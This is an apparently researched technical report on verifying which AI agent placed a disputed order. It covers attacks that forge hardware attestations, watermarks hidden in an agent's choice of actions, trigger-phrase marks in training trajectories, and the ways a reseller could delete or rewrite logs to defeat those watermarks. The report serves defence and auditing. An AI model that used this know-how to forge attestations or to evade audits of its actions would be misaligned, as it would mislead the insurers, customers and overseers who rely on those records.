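In the DDRop attack, the attacker starts a virtual machine with any software and replaces its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's own firmware then signs the false measurement, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a key. The parts cost $159, excluding research and assembly. The researchers have published their circuit designs and firmware, so a later attacker would need less skill than they did.

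These attacks also help a supplier deny a genuine order. It could claim that the reseller forged the attestation, and the attestation alone couldn't disprove this. The insurer would need evidence that the reseller did not control, such as the supplier's billing records or a Web Proof with an independent notary.

### Attacks by software alone

Some attacks do not require physical access. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich described three software attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, which is meant to protect against a host that controls all the ordinary software on a server.

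AMD's server processors contain a security co-processor that sets up the memory protections and signs attestations. It communicates with the rest of the chip over an internal network. According to the researchers' website, XCA, the host's hypervisor and BIOS (the software that starts the computer) can change this network's routing. A dishonest host can therefore divert the co-processor's messages, leaving protections incomplete even though the start-up appears to succeed.

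*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) used this weakness to read and change protected memory and to forge attestations. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) tricked the co-processor into writing values the attacker chose. XCA lists forged attestations as a result of that attack too.

The third attack, Mior, became public in November 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestations described the harmless software. In another test, they read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. To carry out the attack, the host must control the hypervisor, the BIOS and a plug-in device such as a graphics card, as a server's owner normally does. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor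 and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

AMD's promises cover this attack, unlike the physical ones. It lists a firmware fix dated 12 August and planned to give server makers a wider platform update in December. Customers then have to wait for their server maker's version, so some machines will probably remain vulnerable into 2027.

An older AMD processor, EPYC Milan, has a problem that a later update may not repair. AMD wanted the signature on an attestation to prove which firmware version the chip was running, so it derives a different signing key for each version. Leaving out some details, the chip starts with a secret root seed, S_255, and repeatedly hashes it:

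S_{v−1} = Hash(S_v)

Firmware version *v* receives only S_v. The hash works in only one direction, as with the erased log keys, so someone who breaks into version 20 can compute version 19's seed but shouldn't be able to pretend the chip is running version 21.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted a chip's root seed using only software. Anyone with that seed can compute the chip's key for every firmware version and forge attestations for firmware the chip never ran. AMD replies in *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* that firmware released since 2021 blocks the first step of the attack. But Shen and Qin assume that the host can reinstall older firmware, and a verifier cannot tell from a forged attestation whether the host has done so.

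### Genuine attestations that mislead

An attestation can also mislead when the hardware works correctly. The measured program may have a bug, like the guardrail that users can bypass with prompts, or the verifier's software may skip a check, like Veraison's missing nonce comparison. In these cases, the hash correctly identifies a program that doesn't do what people expect.

The host may also be able to influence a program through data that isn't measured. Shen and Qin cite work by Takekoshi and colleagues on ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The attestation doesn't cover these tables, but they can contain instructions that the operating system runs. A malicious host could use them to insert its own code into a virtual machine whose measurement still matches the reference value. The reference value is therefore useful only if the verifier knows which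 inputs it excludes.

#### Attestations from another machine

A host can also relay a genuine attestation from another machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. In the attack, the customer's software checks an honest machine but sends its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and a product called Contrast.

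Binding the output to the attestation limits the damage in the laptop dispute. If the honest machine's program signs only the hashes of its own outputs, the reseller can't attach that machine's attestation to an order from a cheaper agent. The customer's request could still reach the wrong machine, which could read it or act on it without providing an attestation.

An attestation that identifies a machine's state but doesn't cover any output is easier to misuse. Chuang and colleagues ran a workload without any TEE protection, then presented a forged Intel attestation along with an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. A verifier who receives separate evidence about a CPU and a GPU therefore needs proof that the two were working together.

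#### Old firmware that still passes

A chip running outdated firmware can still produce a valid signature. The signature proves which version the chip reported, but the verifier has to decide whether that version is acceptable. AMD publishes minimum values. For one flaw in EPYC Milan, Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the minimum as "TCB[SNP]>=0x1D", which means version 29 or later. A verifier who checks only the signature and the agent's measurement would also accept version 28.

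Choosing the minimum firmware version is harder in a dispute about the past. Suppose the laptop order carries an attestation from March, when the host's firmware was the latest available, and researchers disclose a flaw in that version in August. The host was following the rules in March, but it could have found the flaw before the researchers did. The insurer would need to establish whether the flaw allowed forged measurements or only exposed data, and whether the reseller had the access needed to exploit it.

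#### Reference values and reproducible builds

A measurement identifies a program only if someone can link the two. If the supplier publishes its agent's source code and a reference value, but nobody else can reproduce that value from the code, everyone has to trust the supplier's claim that they match. The supplier could publish harmless code and run something different.

A reproducible build lets independent developers check that a published hash corresponds to the source code. They compile the code with the same tools and get exactly the same file, so the hashes match. Ordinary builds often produce different files for innocent reasons, such as a compiler that inserts the date or a folder name. Developers have to remove these differences before outsiders can compare results.

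Reproducing a build doesn't show that the source code is safe or that the compiler didn't insert malicious code. The method also doesn't work for a model's weights. An outsider can hash a copy of them, but repeating the training would usually be too expensive and would not give identical numbers.

The same problem affects the layers beneath the agent. Shen and Qin describe AMD's security processor and the surrounding hardware as "completely proprietary black boxes", although AMD published part of the firmware in 2023. Dohrmann then found several flaws in the code, including typing errors and missing checks on inputs. Outsiders can review the published part, but an insurer still has to trust AMD for the rest.

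### Limiting the damage

#### Revocation

If a vendor knows that a key has been stolen, it can revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers who check for revocation will then reject new attestations from that key. But the vendor may not learn of the theft, because an attacker who has copied a key has no reason to announce it. DDRop and Mior also produce false attestations without stealing a key. The vendor could instead tell verifiers to reject every vulnerable processor, but that would also shut out many honest hosts.

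Revoking a key also casts doubt on attestations it signed earlier. If Intel revoked the reseller's key in June, the insurer would have to decide whether to trust an attestation from March. A log root deposited with an outsider in March would show that the attestation existed by then, but it wouldn't prove that the key was still secret.

#### Proof of location

Verifiers can reduce the risk of physical attacks by checking where a server is. Each chip has its own certificate, so a cloud company can identify the chips in its guarded data centres, and verifiers can refuse all others. Intel says platform owners can use this method to show which machines they control. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved chips.

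This would help a lot if the reseller rented its server from a large cloud company. The reseller could no longer reach the memory slots or the hypervisor, so it would need help from someone at that company to carry out the attacks described here. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the people who might still have access, including technicians, contractors, anyone who handles the server before delivery, and authorities who can compel the company to cooperate. A list of locations doesn't protect against the cloud company, which controls the hypervisor and BIOS and could use a software attack such as Mior.

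#### Hardware from several vendors

A customer could require evidence from two makes of hardware. For example, the agent could run on an Intel server and send each order through a small program on an AMD server, which would attest to the order before forwarding it. A reseller would then have to defeat the security of both servers to falsify the order.

The second attestation would add little if the reseller owned both servers, because DDRop's interposer works against both Intel and AMD servers, though the researchers forged attestations only on Intel's TDX. Separate owners therefore matter at least as much as separate vendors. The AMD server receives only the order, so the insurer would still depend on Intel's attestation to learn which agent produced it. Running the agent on both servers would not solve this, because a model whose words are sampled at random could produce a different order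 on each.

### Signatures that have to last for years

An insurance claim or lawsuit can take years, and a signature is convincing only while forging one remains infeasible. If someone breaks a signature method in 2032, a forger could then create a fake attestation dated 2026, and the signature on a genuine attestation from that year would no longer distinguish it from the fake.

Much of today's attestation depends on ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature method. Shen and Qin say that AMD's chip-specific attestation keys use it, and Keysight identifies the SGX key taken in WireTap as an ECDSA key. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public one. Post-quantum methods rely on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently.

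Advances in mathematics could also weaken a signature method, including a post-quantum one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation, and no production system depended on it. A cautious signer can attach two signatures, one from an established method and one from a post-quantum standard. The signer can then tell verifiers to require both, so that a forger would have to break both methods.

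The supplier can add a second signature to its logs through a software update, but it can't choose how a chip signs attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will favour TDX and add post-quantum cryptography to its confidential computing. A buyer should ask whether that covers the whole attestation chain, from the chip's signature up to the root certificate. If the root still used ECDSA, someone who broke it could issue a certificate for their own post-quantum key and use that key to sign false attestations.

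Existing evidence can stay verifiable after its signature method is broken, but only if someone renews it before then. The customer could hash the laptop attestation together with its certificates and log receipt, then ask a timestamping authority to sign the hash with a stronger method. A verifier in 2035 could then rely on the newer signature to show that the attestation existed before ECDSA failed. A timestamp added after the failure could just as easily cover a forgery, and even a timely one would not correct an attestation that was already false.

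## Placing a watermark in the agent's choice of actions

An unsigned log still lists what the agent did. A supplier that controls how its agent chooses between actions can hide a pattern in those choices and later look for it in any copy of the log.

Developers already watermark text in a similar way. In a common design, software uses a secret key to sort the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. A detector with the same key counts the green tokens. Each token adds only a little evidence, but a long passage contains enough tokens for the detector to find the watermark.

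### Why word-level watermarks fade in agents' logs

An agent's log records its tool calls but little of the text that led to them, so it lacks most of the tokens that carried a text watermark. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, 82.8% of which showed outsiders only the agent's final actions.

The tokens that do reach the log leave little room for a watermark. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (Meng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that, in trajectories from maths problems, a model's uncertainty about each token peaked at the start of each action and then fell. Once a model has begun to write a call to a purchasing tool, for example, it can predict most of the rest, and a watermark that pushed it towards a different token could easily break the call.

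Watermarking the actions avoids these problems, but an agent takes far fewer actions than it writes tokens. Gao and colleagues counted the decisions in which an agent had at least two candidates and did not end the task. They found about 1.4 per task on ToolBench, a test of tool use with real-world APIs, and 23 to 25 steps per task on ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a text-based simulation. Many decisions are also nearly forced. If an agent has to heat a potato and is standing at the microwave with it, there is one sensible move, and a watermark that favours another may ruin the task.

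### How an action watermark works

The designs below all follow the same steps:

1. The environment supplies a list of candidate actions.
2. The model gives each candidate a probability.
3. A program combines the secret key with some context, such as the round number or the previous actions, to compute numbers that look random.
4. The program uses these numbers and the probabilities to choose an action, which the agent carries out.
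5. Later, a detector with the key recomputes the numbers from the log and tests whether the recorded choices fit them better than chance would allow.

The context in step 3 largely determines which edits a watermark can survive, because the detector needs the same context to recompute the numbers.

A model normally names its next action, but in step 2 it is prompted to give a probability for every candidate, and the program makes the draw. If the model's list is unreadable, Gao and colleagues' program treats all the candidates as equally likely, which makes the mark easier to detect but ignores the model's judgement at that step.

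These watermarks are embedded in the agent's choice of tool, not in the details of the call. If the reseller changes forty laptops to one in the log, the watermark survives, so it is not evidence of how many laptops the agent ordered.

As a running example, suppose the purchasing agent has found a suitable laptop. For its next action, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to comparing prices elsewhere, 0.3 to asking the customer to confirm, and 0.1 to placing the order.

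### Agent Guide

The simplest approach is to make some actions more likely. *Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the key and the round number to select a subset of the candidates, called the guided actions. The program multiplies the probability of each guided action by 1 + γ, where γ is the bias strength, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In the example, suppose γ is 0.5 and the guided actions are asking the customer and placing the order. The three values become 0.6, 0.45 and 0.15, and dividing by their total of 1.2 gives probabilities of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The agent now chooses a guided action 50% of the time instead of 40%. It is also slightly more likely to order the laptop without asking.

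The detector counts how many of *N* choices fell among the guided actions. If *X* did, and the guided actions made up a share *p*₀ of the candidates, it computes

z = (X − N·p₀) / √(N·p₀·(1 − p₀))

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what an unmarked agent would produce on average.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated social-media users with six possible behaviours, such as liking, sharing and downloading. They ran users with each of six personalities for 50 rounds with the watermark and 50 without it. The marked runs scored between 3.96 and 4.81 and the unmarked runs between 0 and 1.41, so a threshold of 2 separated all the marked runs from the unmarked ones. With three guided behaviours in each round, these scores correspond to marked users choosing a guided behaviour in 39 to 42 of the 50 rounds, and unmarked users in 25 to 30.

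The experiment is too small to establish a low false positive rate, because twelve unmarked runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. The bias also seems to have been strong. If all six behaviours had been equally likely, the minimum strength of 0.5 would have produced about 30 guided choices in 50 rounds, not 40. A stronger bias makes the mark easier to find but changes the agent's behaviour more, and Huang and colleagues left for later work the question of whether the resulting actions look natural.

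### AgentMark

In *AgentMark*, the same research group (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) then designed a watermark that does not change the probabilities of the agent's actions. The watermark also encodes an identifier, such as a customer's account number, in the agent's choices, so a detector can identify which copy of the agent acted.

The program first splits the probabilities into groups of equally likely actions. For the laptop example, the groups are:

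| Group | Chance of drawing this group |
|---|---|
| compare prices | 0.3 |
| compare prices, ask the customer | 0.4 |
| compare prices, ask the customer, place the order | 0.3 |

Drawing a group and then picking uniformly among its actions gives the original probabilities. For example, the agent compares prices with probability 0.3 + 0.4/2 + 0.3/3 = 0.6 and places the order with probability 0.3/3 = 0.1.

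The program draws the group with keyed numbers and uses hidden bits to pick the action within it. In the group of two, another keyed number determines which action stands for 0 and which for 1. To someone without the key, the two actions look equally likely. A detector with the key can work out the group and the assignment, then read the bit from the action the agent took. A group of one carries no bits, and a group of three carries 1.5 on average, so this decision carries an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.85 bits.

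AgentMark encodes the identifier so that the detector can recover it even if some log entries are missing. Each hidden bit records whether a keyed selection of the identifier's bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each bit the detector recovers gives one equation about the identifier, and any large enough set of independent equations determines it.

The detector also needs extra equations, because an unrelated log may happen to fit some identifier. In simulations with a 128-bit identifier, 60.6% of unmarked logs passed the check when the detector had exactly 128 equations. With eight extra equations, 0.4% passed, and with 14 or more, none of 1,000 logs did. Each extra equation roughly halves the false positive rate.

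In Huang and colleagues' main tests, agents carried about 25 to 28 bits per household task in ALFWorld but only 4.9 per tool-use task in ToolBench. At those rates, collecting 136 equations would take five or six ALFWorld tasks or about 28 ToolBench tasks. A shorter identifier needs less evidence. For an 8-bit one, which can distinguish 256 agents, collecting 16 equations would take about four ToolBench tasks.

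#### Effects on task success

Huang et al. and Gao et al. both compared AgentMark with a strongly biased watermark, which multiplied the weight of half the candidates by about 7.4. The two studies used different models, so the rows are comparable only within each study.

| Study | Test | No watermark | Biased watermark | AgentMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ALFWorld, familiar settings | 89.5% | 78.8% | 89.3% |
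| Huang and colleagues | ALFWorld, new settings | 96.8% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | ToolBench | 59.9% | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| Gao and colleagues | ALFWorld, familiar settings | 82.4% | 74.3% | 84.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | ALFWorld, new settings | 81.3% | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| Gao and colleagues | ToolBench | 77.2% | 77.6% | 78.9% |

AgentMark stayed close to the unmarked agent throughout, while the bias did the most harm on long household tasks. The drop from 89.5% to 78.8% should be treated with caution, because it doesn't match the same paper's results for six kinds of household task. Their unweighted average falls by only about 3 points, from 91.0% to 87.8%, and no single weighting of the six reproduces both overall figures. The 8-point drop that Gao and colleagues measured agrees with their detailed results, so it is the better estimate.

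The guarantee covers only the probabilities that the model outputs when prompted for them, which might differ from how it would otherwise have acted. To check whether this prompting reduces the agent's success rate, Huang and colleagues also ran an ordinary agent that output only its next action. It succeeded in 83.1% of the familiar household tasks and 59.6% of the ToolBench tasks, so listing probabilities did no visible harm and may have helped.

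AgentMark can run alongside a text watermark. In 149 ToolBench trajectories, AgentMark correctly decoded the identifier from the actions, while SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, remained detectable in 96.6% of the written output.

AgentMark's main weakness is that its detector needs the probabilities from each step and the exact context, including what the agent observed. Huang and colleagues reworded the observations in 134 household tasks without changing their meaning and had the model generate its probabilities again. The chosen action stayed the same in 49% of steps, and the detector recovered the right bits in only 17% of the marked steps. A reseller that paraphrases its logs could therefore seriously damage the identifier.

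### SeqWM

Missing entries cause a different problem for Agent Guide. If someone deletes the third action, the detector compares the original fourth action with the guided subset for round three, and every later comparison is also off by one. In a log of 50 actions with five random deletions, only the first seven or eight actions, on average, would still be compared with the subset for the correct round.

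SeqWM, designed by An and colleagues, uses the agent's last three actions instead of the round number. If the agent searches, opens a page and searches again, the key gives the same result wherever that sequence occurs in the log. The detector tests each action against the three before it, so it doesn't need the action's position in the log.

Deleting one action can disturb at most four of these tests, its own and those of the three actions after it. A log of 50 actions allows 47 tests, so five deletions would leave at least 27 intact.

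To embed the mark, the program selects eight subsets of the candidates and counts how many of them contain each action. If an action with probability *p* is in *s* of the eight subsets, its new weight is

max(p, 0.2) × exp(2s/8)

The program then rescales the weights into probabilities. An action in all eight subsets gets about 7.4 times the weight it would get if it were in none of them.

#### Testing against random keys

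The tests overlap because each action also serves as context for the next three. They are not independent, so the formula for *z* in Agent Guide would understate how much the score varies by chance. An and colleagues instead compute the score again with 1,000 random keys. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random keys that score at least as high) / 1,001

An agent's habits affect its score under every key, but only the true key matches the watermark. If the log is unmarked, the true key is no more likely than any other to score highest. This controls the false positive rate without assumptions about how the agent behaves. With 1,000 keys, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so an auditor who wants stronger evidence has to try more keys.

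An and colleagues tested SeqWM with three small open models on ToolBench, ALFWorld and a simulated social network. It reached p = 0.001 in eight of the nine combinations of model and environment, and 0.010 in the other. Agent Guide and AgentMark never got below p = 0.032. The team acknowledges that this isn't a fair test of AgentMark, which is designed to carry an identifier. Agent Guide's failure is harder to explain, since it scored about 4 or higher in its own experiment. The two experiments used different models and lists of actions, and comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

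The team also deleted up to half of the actions at random. SeqWM's detection rate stayed near perfect at low deletion rates and then declined gradually, while Agent Guide's collapsed after a few deletions.

A version with one subset instead of eight stayed close to chance even with a stronger bias, although the paper's approximation predicts a clearer signal with fewer subsets. The two versions probably differed in some other way too.

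#### The cost of the probability floor

SeqWM changes the agent's behaviour, and the minimum weight of 0.2 in its formula can change it a lot. Suppose one action has a probability of 90% and nine others share the remaining 10%. The minimum raises the nine actions' total weight to 1.8, compared with 0.9 for the most likely action. That action's probability falls from 90% to 33% even before SeqWM applies the keyed bias.

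An and colleagues state that SeqWM preserves the agent's usefulness, but they report no task success rates. A provider should measure task success before using these settings, given how a milder change affected household tasks in the other studies.

### The keyed exponential race

Like AgentMark, Gao and colleagues' scheme leaves the probability of each action unchanged, but it uses a key that depends on recent actions. It places one watermark in the agent's choice of actions and another in the number of log entries for each decision. The second is meant to survive a reseller rewriting the log.

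For the choice of action, the program combines the key with the actions recorded at the previous step and computes a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate. It then holds a race in which each candidate's finishing time is

time = −ln(r) / p

The candidate with the shortest time wins, and the agent carries it out. In the laptop example, suppose the keyed numbers are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2:

| Action | Probability *p* | Keyed number *r* | −ln(*r*) | Time |
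|---|---|---|---|---|
| compare prices | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| ask the customer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| place the order | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 16.1 |

The agent asks the customer, even though comparing prices was twice as likely beforehand.

#### Why the race preserves the probabilities

To anyone without the key, *r* looks like a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then −ln(*r*) follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Exponential distributions describe waiting times for events that occur at a constant rate, such as radioactive decays. Dividing −ln(*r*) by *p* gives the waiting time for an event with rate *p*.

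For an action to win at time *t*, its own event must occur at that moment, which has density *p*·exp(−*pt*), and none of the others may have occurred yet. The chance that another action with probability *q* has not yet finished is exp(−*qt*). All the probabilities add up to 1, so multiplying these terms together gives *p*·exp(−*t*). Adding this up over all possible times gives

P(action wins) = ∫₀^∞ p·exp(−t) dt = p

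The race therefore selects each action with exactly the probability that the model gave it.

This guarantee applies to each decision on its own. If the agent repeats an action and then faces the same candidates with the same probabilities, it gets the same keyed numbers and makes the same choice. An agent without the watermark might choose differently the second time. The detector counts such repeats only once, so they don't inflate the evidence.

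#### Scoring the choices

An action is more likely to win if its keyed number is high, and the detector looks for this tendency. It recomputes *r* for the action in the log and gives the decision a score of

score = −ln(1 − r)

In the example, *r* was 0.8, so the score is −ln(0.2) = 1.61. If an unmarked agent had made the choice, *r* would be unrelated to it, and the score would average 1.

One score of 1.61 proves very little, because an unmarked decision would score at least that much 20% of the time. The detector therefore adds up the scores. For *n* decisions with a total of *X*, it computes

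z = (X − n) / √n

An unmarked log should give a value near 0, and flagging logs with values above 2.33 produces a false positive rate of about 1%. This threshold is slightly too lenient when a log contains few decisions, so Gao and colleagues also provide an exact p-value based on the gamma distribution.

### How many decisions a detector needs

The strength of the mark depends on how open the agent's choices are. Entropy measures this openness:

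H = −Σ p·ln(p)

Entropy is 0 when one action is certain and largest when all the candidates are equally likely. The laptop decision has an entropy of about 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

Gao and colleagues proved that a marked decision has an average score of at least

1 + H/2

For decisions like the laptop one, this guarantees an average of at least 1.45, which is 0.45 more than the average for unmarked decisions. The expected *z* after *n* such decisions is therefore at least 0.45√*n*, which reaches 2.33 after about 27 decisions.

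The true average is higher than this minimum, and their formulas also give it exactly. The average score depends on how likely the winning action was, because an unlikely action needs an unusually high keyed number to win. If the winner's probability is 1/*N* for a whole number *N*, the average score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. For placing the order, which has a probability of 1/10, this is 2.93. A more general version of the formula gives 1.36 for comparing prices and 1.92 for asking the customer. The overall average is

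0.6 × 1.36 + 0.3 × 1.92 + 0.1 × 2.93 ≈ 1.69

With an average surplus of 0.69, about 12 decisions are enough for an expected *z* of 2.33.

With an expected value equal to the threshold, the detector would miss the watermark roughly half the time. The exact test also requires a somewhat higher total when there are only 12 decisions. The supplier would need roughly three dozen decisions like this one for a 90% chance of detection at a 1% false positive rate.

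A forced choice provides no evidence of the watermark. If only one action is possible, the agent takes it whatever its keyed number is, so the score averages 1, as it would without a watermark. A nearly forced choice provides very little. When one action has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the average score is only about 1.05, and it would take about 2,300 such decisions to reach an expected *z* of 2.33. Every watermark that preserves the probabilities has this problem, because the key can't influence an action that is certain. A biased watermark can get a signal from a nearly forced choice, but only by sometimes making the agent take an action it had good reason to avoid.

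#### Results on ToolBench and ALFWorld

The benchmarks show the same pattern. On ToolBench, Gao and colleagues pooled the decisions from 20 or 50 short tasks and got an average *z* of about 4.5 from the choice of actions. On ALFWorld, they pooled about 140 long tasks and got *z* values of 94 in familiar settings and 103 in new ones. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected the mark from a single ALFWorld trajectory 87% to 94% of the time, but a single ToolBench trajectory was not enough to detect any watermark they tried.

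Task success barely changed with both watermarks in place. The agent completed 83.6% of the familiar household tasks, compared with 82.4% without a watermark, and 76.6% of the ToolBench tasks, compared with 77.2%.

When the detector used the wrong key, *z* should in theory have been close to 0, but it averaged −4.5 on the familiar household tasks and −2.4 on the new ones. This shows that real logs depart from the theory's assumptions, but it doesn't weaken a positive result, because negative values make false alarms less likely.

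#### What this means for the laptop order

The purchase in the reseller dispute may have involved only two decisions by the model, to search for laptops and to place the order. If both were as open as the decision in the example, their expected total score would be about 3.4, but the exact test requires about 6.6 for a false positive rate of 1%. The supplier would rarely be able to identify its agent from this purchase alone.

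It could pool the order with the reseller's other trajectories. But as with an audit of many answers, a strong result would show only that the supplier's agent produced many of the trajectories, not that it produced the one for this order.

The detectors also differ in what they need besides the key and the list of chosen actions:

| Design | Context combined with the key | Keeps the stated probabilities | What else the detector needs |
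|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Guide | round number | no | the candidates and the original numbering |
| AgentMark | observation and recent history | yes | that context and the probabilities at each step |
| SeqWM | last three actions | no | the candidates |
| Exponential race | previous step's actions | yes | the candidates |

A reseller's log might not include the candidates. Gao and colleagues assume that the verifier can get them from the environment, for example from the list of tools the agent could use. For a live shop, someone would have to save the list of candidates at the time of purchase.

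### Detecting models trained on stolen trajectories

Some watermarks for agents are instead meant to protect collections of trajectories, which a competitor could copy and use to train its own agent. Good trajectories are valuable for training, and Meng and colleagues cite a cost of about $100 for each annotated software task.

Meng and colleagues designed ActHook to detect this. The owner of the collection adds harmless extra actions to some trajectories, such as checking that a file exists just after creating it, and adds a secret phrase to their prompts. A model trained on the collection learns to perform the extra action when the prompt contains the phrase. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the same tasks with and without the phrase and compares how often it performs the action.

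The experiments covered agents for maths, web search and software engineering. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the watermark test had an average AUC of 94.3, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation between marked and unmarked models. The AUC stayed above 85 after the training data was filtered, paraphrased or summarised.

An and colleagues describe AgentWM, which instead protects an agent from imitation by making it favour one of several sequences of tool calls that achieve the same result. An imitator trained on the agent's output should pick up the same preference, which a statistical test can detect.

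Either method could help the supplier if it suspected that the reseller had trained the cheaper agent on its logs. But the evidence would concern that agent's training, not which agent placed the order.

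## When the record-holder edits the log

The supplier can look for its watermark only in the log that reaches the verifier, and the reseller could have edited that log first. Gao and colleagues designed their watermark for cases where the supplier's agent did the work and the reseller wants to make that impossible to prove.

Audits give good reason to expect dishonest middlemen. *KBF* (2026), a method that tests relays with questions near the edge of a model's knowledge, flagged 7 of 28 endpoints as inconsistent with the official model. Resellers also don't need to write their own software. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 shadow APIs, and 11 of them run on open-source programs that route requests and manage the resale of access. But both audits compared answers, so they don't show how often resellers edit trajectories.

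### Deleting and rewriting

Gao and colleagues divide a log into groups. Each group starts with one decision by the agent and includes every observation up to the next decision. The laptop order might fill four groups:

| Group | Decision | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search for laptops | the shop's list |
| 2 | open a product page | the page, with its warning about refunds |
| 3 | compare prices elsewhere | another shop's price |
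| 4 | place the order | the shop's confirmation |

A deletion attack removes observations, such as the page with the warning or a reply that names the supplier. In Gao and colleagues' model, the reseller keeps all the decisions, because the agent carried them out and a missing one would contradict other records of the purchase. A rewriting attack changes what the entries contain but keeps the log's skeleton, which is the number, order and type (decision or observation) of its entries. For example, the reseller might paraphrase the warning and rename the tool "search_products" to "find_items".

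A detector has to recompute its keyed numbers from the log. In Agent Guide, these numbers depend on each entry's position, so deleting one entry gives the detector the wrong numbers for every later entry. If the numbers instead depend on the content just before each decision, the deletion affects only the next decision.

Rewriting has the opposite effect. A reseller that renames every tool changes every number that depends on the tools' names, but each entry keeps its position. Gao and colleagues conclude that no single key can survive both attacks, so they place two watermarks in each trajectory, with separate keys.

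### The selection channel

The selection channel marks the agent's choice of actions using a keyed exponential race, whose numbers depend on what the log recorded in the previous group. If the reseller deletes each observation with probability *r*, a group with at most two observations stays intact with probability at least (1 − *r*)². At 70% deletion this bound is 9%, so at least 9% of the guaranteed signal survives on average. Deletion weakens the evidence but does not reverse it, because the decisions remain in the log.

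Rewriting the log can reverse the watermark evidence. In the earlier example, the agent's decision to ask the customer to confirm scored 1.61. If the reseller changes the log to show that the agent placed the order, whose keyed number was 0.2, the score falls to −ln(0.8) = 0.22. Unmarked decisions average 1, and actions the watermark did not select average less, so pooling more rewritten logs makes the evidence against the watermark look stronger.

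### The tally channel

The tally channel hides a pattern in the number of observations in each group. The program combines a second key with the task's identifier and the group's number to get a value between 0 and 1. If the value is below 0.5, the group should contain one observation. Otherwise it should contain two, so the program adds a redundant record after the real observation.

A redundant record follows by a fixed rule from what the log already contains, so it tells the agent nothing new. For example, it could repeat how many laptops the shop had listed. Creating it calls no tool, and because it isn't a decision, it doesn't start a new group. The laptop order might get these targets:

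| Group | Keyed value | Target | Redundant record added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | one observation | no |
| 2 | 0.77 | two observations | yes |
| 3 | 0.62 | two observations | yes |
| 4 | 0.12 | one observation | no |

The detector recomputes the targets and counts the groups that match. An agent that doesn't have the key matches each target with a probability of one half, so the probability that all *n* groups match by chance is 2^−*n*. For 30 groups, this is about 1 in a billion. The probability that at least 29 of the 30 match by chance is about 1 in 35 million. Groups with zero observations or more than two can never match, which makes false alarms even rarer.

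All four groups would match by chance one time in 16, so the laptop order alone would prove little. At the rates Gao and colleagues measured, collecting 30 groups takes about 22 ToolBench tasks or two ALFWorld tasks. Some log formats may not allow extra entries. If the program can add only 80% of the records it needs, about 90% of the groups will match instead of all of them.

For *X* matches among *n* groups, the score is

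z = (X − n/2) / √(n/4)

which equals √*n* when every group matches.

### Combining the two channels

Each channel produces its own p-value, and the detector reports a watermark if either is at most α/2, which keeps the overall false positive rate at or below α. With α at 1%, each channel has at most a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. The tally channel alone can meet the 0.5% threshold with eight matching groups, because 2^−8 is about 0.4%.

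Gao and colleagues prove that rewriting can't change the tally result. The number of observations, the group's number and the task's identifier all stay the same, so the detector's calculation does too. This conclusion follows directly from their definition of rewriting, which excludes adding or removing any entry.

Their joint-erasure theorem covers a reseller that tries to defeat both channels. To weaken the tally, it has to add or delete entries. To reduce the selection channel's expected *z* to a threshold θ, it also has to corrupt at least

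a ≥ h·m / (2 + h) − θ√m

of the *m* decisions, where every decision has an entropy of at least *h*. For 200 decisions as open as the laptop one, with a threshold of 2, the reseller would have to corrupt at least 34.

This guarantee is weak for short or predictable logs. With the same entropy and threshold, the formula requires no corruption for 41 decisions or fewer, and a single nearly forced decision brings *h* close to zero. The theorem also assumes the reseller picks its targets without considering their scores. A reseller that reads the log can guess which actions were unusual, and those tend to carry the most evidence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such a reseller could do better than the formula allows, but do not establish by how much.

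### Results on ToolBench and ALFWorld

With both channels in place, the agent's success rate was 9 points higher than with the strongly biased watermark on familiar ALFWorld tasks, 3 points higher in new settings and 1 point lower on ToolBench. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also did better with both channels on ALFWorld, succeeding on 63.8% of tasks against 60.7% in familiar settings and 67.2% against 62.9% in new ones. In the main tests, GPT-5.4-mini both ran the agent and judged its success, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates.

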